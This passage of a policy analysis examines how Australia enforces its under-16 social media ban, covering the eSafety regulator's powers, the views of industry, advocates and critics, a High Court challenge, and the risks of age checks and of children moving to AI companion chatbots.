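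The Senate then sent the bill to an eight-week inquiry. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that platforms would use the time to delete incriminating material. The inquiry backed the bill in late August, and by October eSafety was using the new powers. Its guidance now lists the maximum penalty as A$109.2 million, presumably because the value of a penalty unit has risen.

Evidence from outside the company is the most useful addition. A firm that sells age checks can tell eSafety how many attempts it advised a platform to allow, which makes it harder for the platform to describe a lax limit as normal. Doubling the maximum fine may matter less for now. The Greens senator David Shoebridge reasonably asked why Parliament should double a fine that the regulator had never used.

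Pinsent Masons reports the opposite criticism, that the law had not had enough time to work. This is a fair objection to the surveys, which looked at the law after only three months, but it is a less convincing defence of platforms that had a year's notice and still let people declare their own age.

#### Is enforcement the common problem?

The under-16 rule largely had the same problems as the industry codes, even though Parliament wrote it without asking the industry for a draft. Compliance was patchy, and the regulator depended at first on what companies told it and had not reached court by late October. Moving a rule from a code into a statute fixes none of these problems unless the regulator also gets better evidence and uses it.

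The comparison is an imperfect test of direct regulation, though, because Parliament set the goal but companies still decide much of what happens in practice. The "reasonable steps" requirement lets platforms choose their methods, and each company even has to judge for itself whether the law covers it. A rule against letting anyone open an account just by typing in a birthday would be far easier to enforce, because an investigator could test it in five minutes.

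Britain's requirement for age checks on pornography sites is closer to such a rule, and many sites complied within months. But they had an easier job, since they had to check visitors' ages before letting them in, while social networks had to remove children who already had accounts and wanted to keep them.

Australia's duty of care, which requires "appropriate action", may have the same problem as "reasonable steps". Better enforcement can't strengthen a weak draft or extend a law to services outside its scope.

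### Who wants which remedy

#### Companies

Meta wants a "single reliable age signal" from the phone's operating system or app store. This would spare users from proving their age to every app and could help small companion services that can't build a good age check. It would also move the job of checking ages, and probably some of the blame, to Apple and Google. The proposal is somewhat less convincing because, according to eSafety's update, some platforms had not adopted the age signals already available, even after years of arguing that app stores should do more.

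Trade bodies have generally preferred narrow laws aimed at proven harm and codes that their members help to write. The US government has taken up their complaint about cost. Its ambassador, David Brat, said that Australia's duty of care would impose "disproportionate compliance burdens on American companies" (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia passes online safety law*). American companies run most of the services that Australian children use, so even a neutral law would burden them more than others.

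#### Child safety groups and researchers

Child safety groups agree that voluntary measures are too weak, but disagree on what should replace them. Reset.Tech wants regulators to write the codes, Common Sense Media supported strict limits on which chatbots children may use, and the Molly Rose Foundation would rather restrict feeds than ban under-16s from social media.

Angus and Parker also prefer safer design to age limits. They argue that keeping teenagers off a few platforms does nothing about the feeds and business models that make those platforms harmful. Scamps, an independent member of Australia's Parliament, goes further in *speaking to the strengthening enforcement for social media minimum age bill*, saying that the ban removed platforms' obligation to make their content safe. That overstates the legal change, because the industry codes still applied to social media. But she is right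 that a child who passes as an adult may lose the protections designed for teenagers. The same could happen on a chatbot that provides its safer version only to users it classifies as under 18.

#### Regulators

Regulators mostly ask for more power to inspect AI systems or to act on unpaid fines. Their own records support these requests better than they support another round of codes. But both regulators have rarely used their strongest existing powers against large platforms, so it is unclear whether they would use new ones.

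#### Privacy and free expression

The Institute of Public Affairs, a free-market think tank, describes the new Australian powers as an invitation to "regulatory fishing expeditions" in *Coercive new powers for eSafety to enforce u16 social media ban*. According to MLex's *Australian Senate inquiry backs stronger enforcement powers for social-media ban* (2026), the Senate committee that backed the bill acknowledged a related concern, that the powers are broad enough to reach children and parents. Parliament could have answered this second concern by exempting families, since companies hold the evidence that matters.

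Australia's opposition wants parents to decide and technology companies to be more transparent. Sarah Henderson's *Coalition backs parents and transparency as Labor pushes sweeping new eSafety powers* sets out that position, although in July she had said the same bill needed to be tougher. Parental control is limited for companion chatbots because fewer than half of the parents whose children used one knew about it.

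Reddit and a group called the Digital Freedom Project have challenged the under-16 law in the High Court. They argue that it places too great a burden on political communication, which the Australian constitution protects by implication. The court scheduled hearings for 3 and 4 November 2026. This argument would be weaker for a companion chatbot than for a social network, where teenagers discuss politics with other people.

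#### Do age checks burden everyone?

Age checks reduce users' privacy whichever method a platform uses. Some platforms logged out every Australian account holder and made them pass a check before they could return, so adults had to give a face scan or some other evidence to an outside company. Platforms that guessed ages from behaviour spared most adults this step, but they had to analyse more of what people did, and some took months to flag a likely child.

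eSafety found no widespread wrongful blocking of people aged 16 or over, so in that respect the burden of age checks has so far been smaller than critics feared. That may be partly because the checks were lax. A stricter system would block more children, but also more adults who look young. A chatbot company could reduce the number of checks by making the careful version the default and asking for proof of age only when somebody wants sexual content.

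#### Do blocked children go somewhere worse?

The early Australian evidence doesn't show children moving from social media to chatbots. *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far* (Holt, 2026) reports no statistically significant change in their use of AI chatbots. But this is a weak test of the objection, because most of the children hadn't left social media.

The risk seems greater when children move from one chatbot to another. When Character.AI closed its chat to under-18s, a lonely 15-year-old who lost a favourite character could have looked for a replacement on a smaller service with fewer safeguards. Closing the best-known app to children helps that child only if the regulator also deals with the smaller ones, or if the assistant already on the child's phone responds well when the child turns to it instead.
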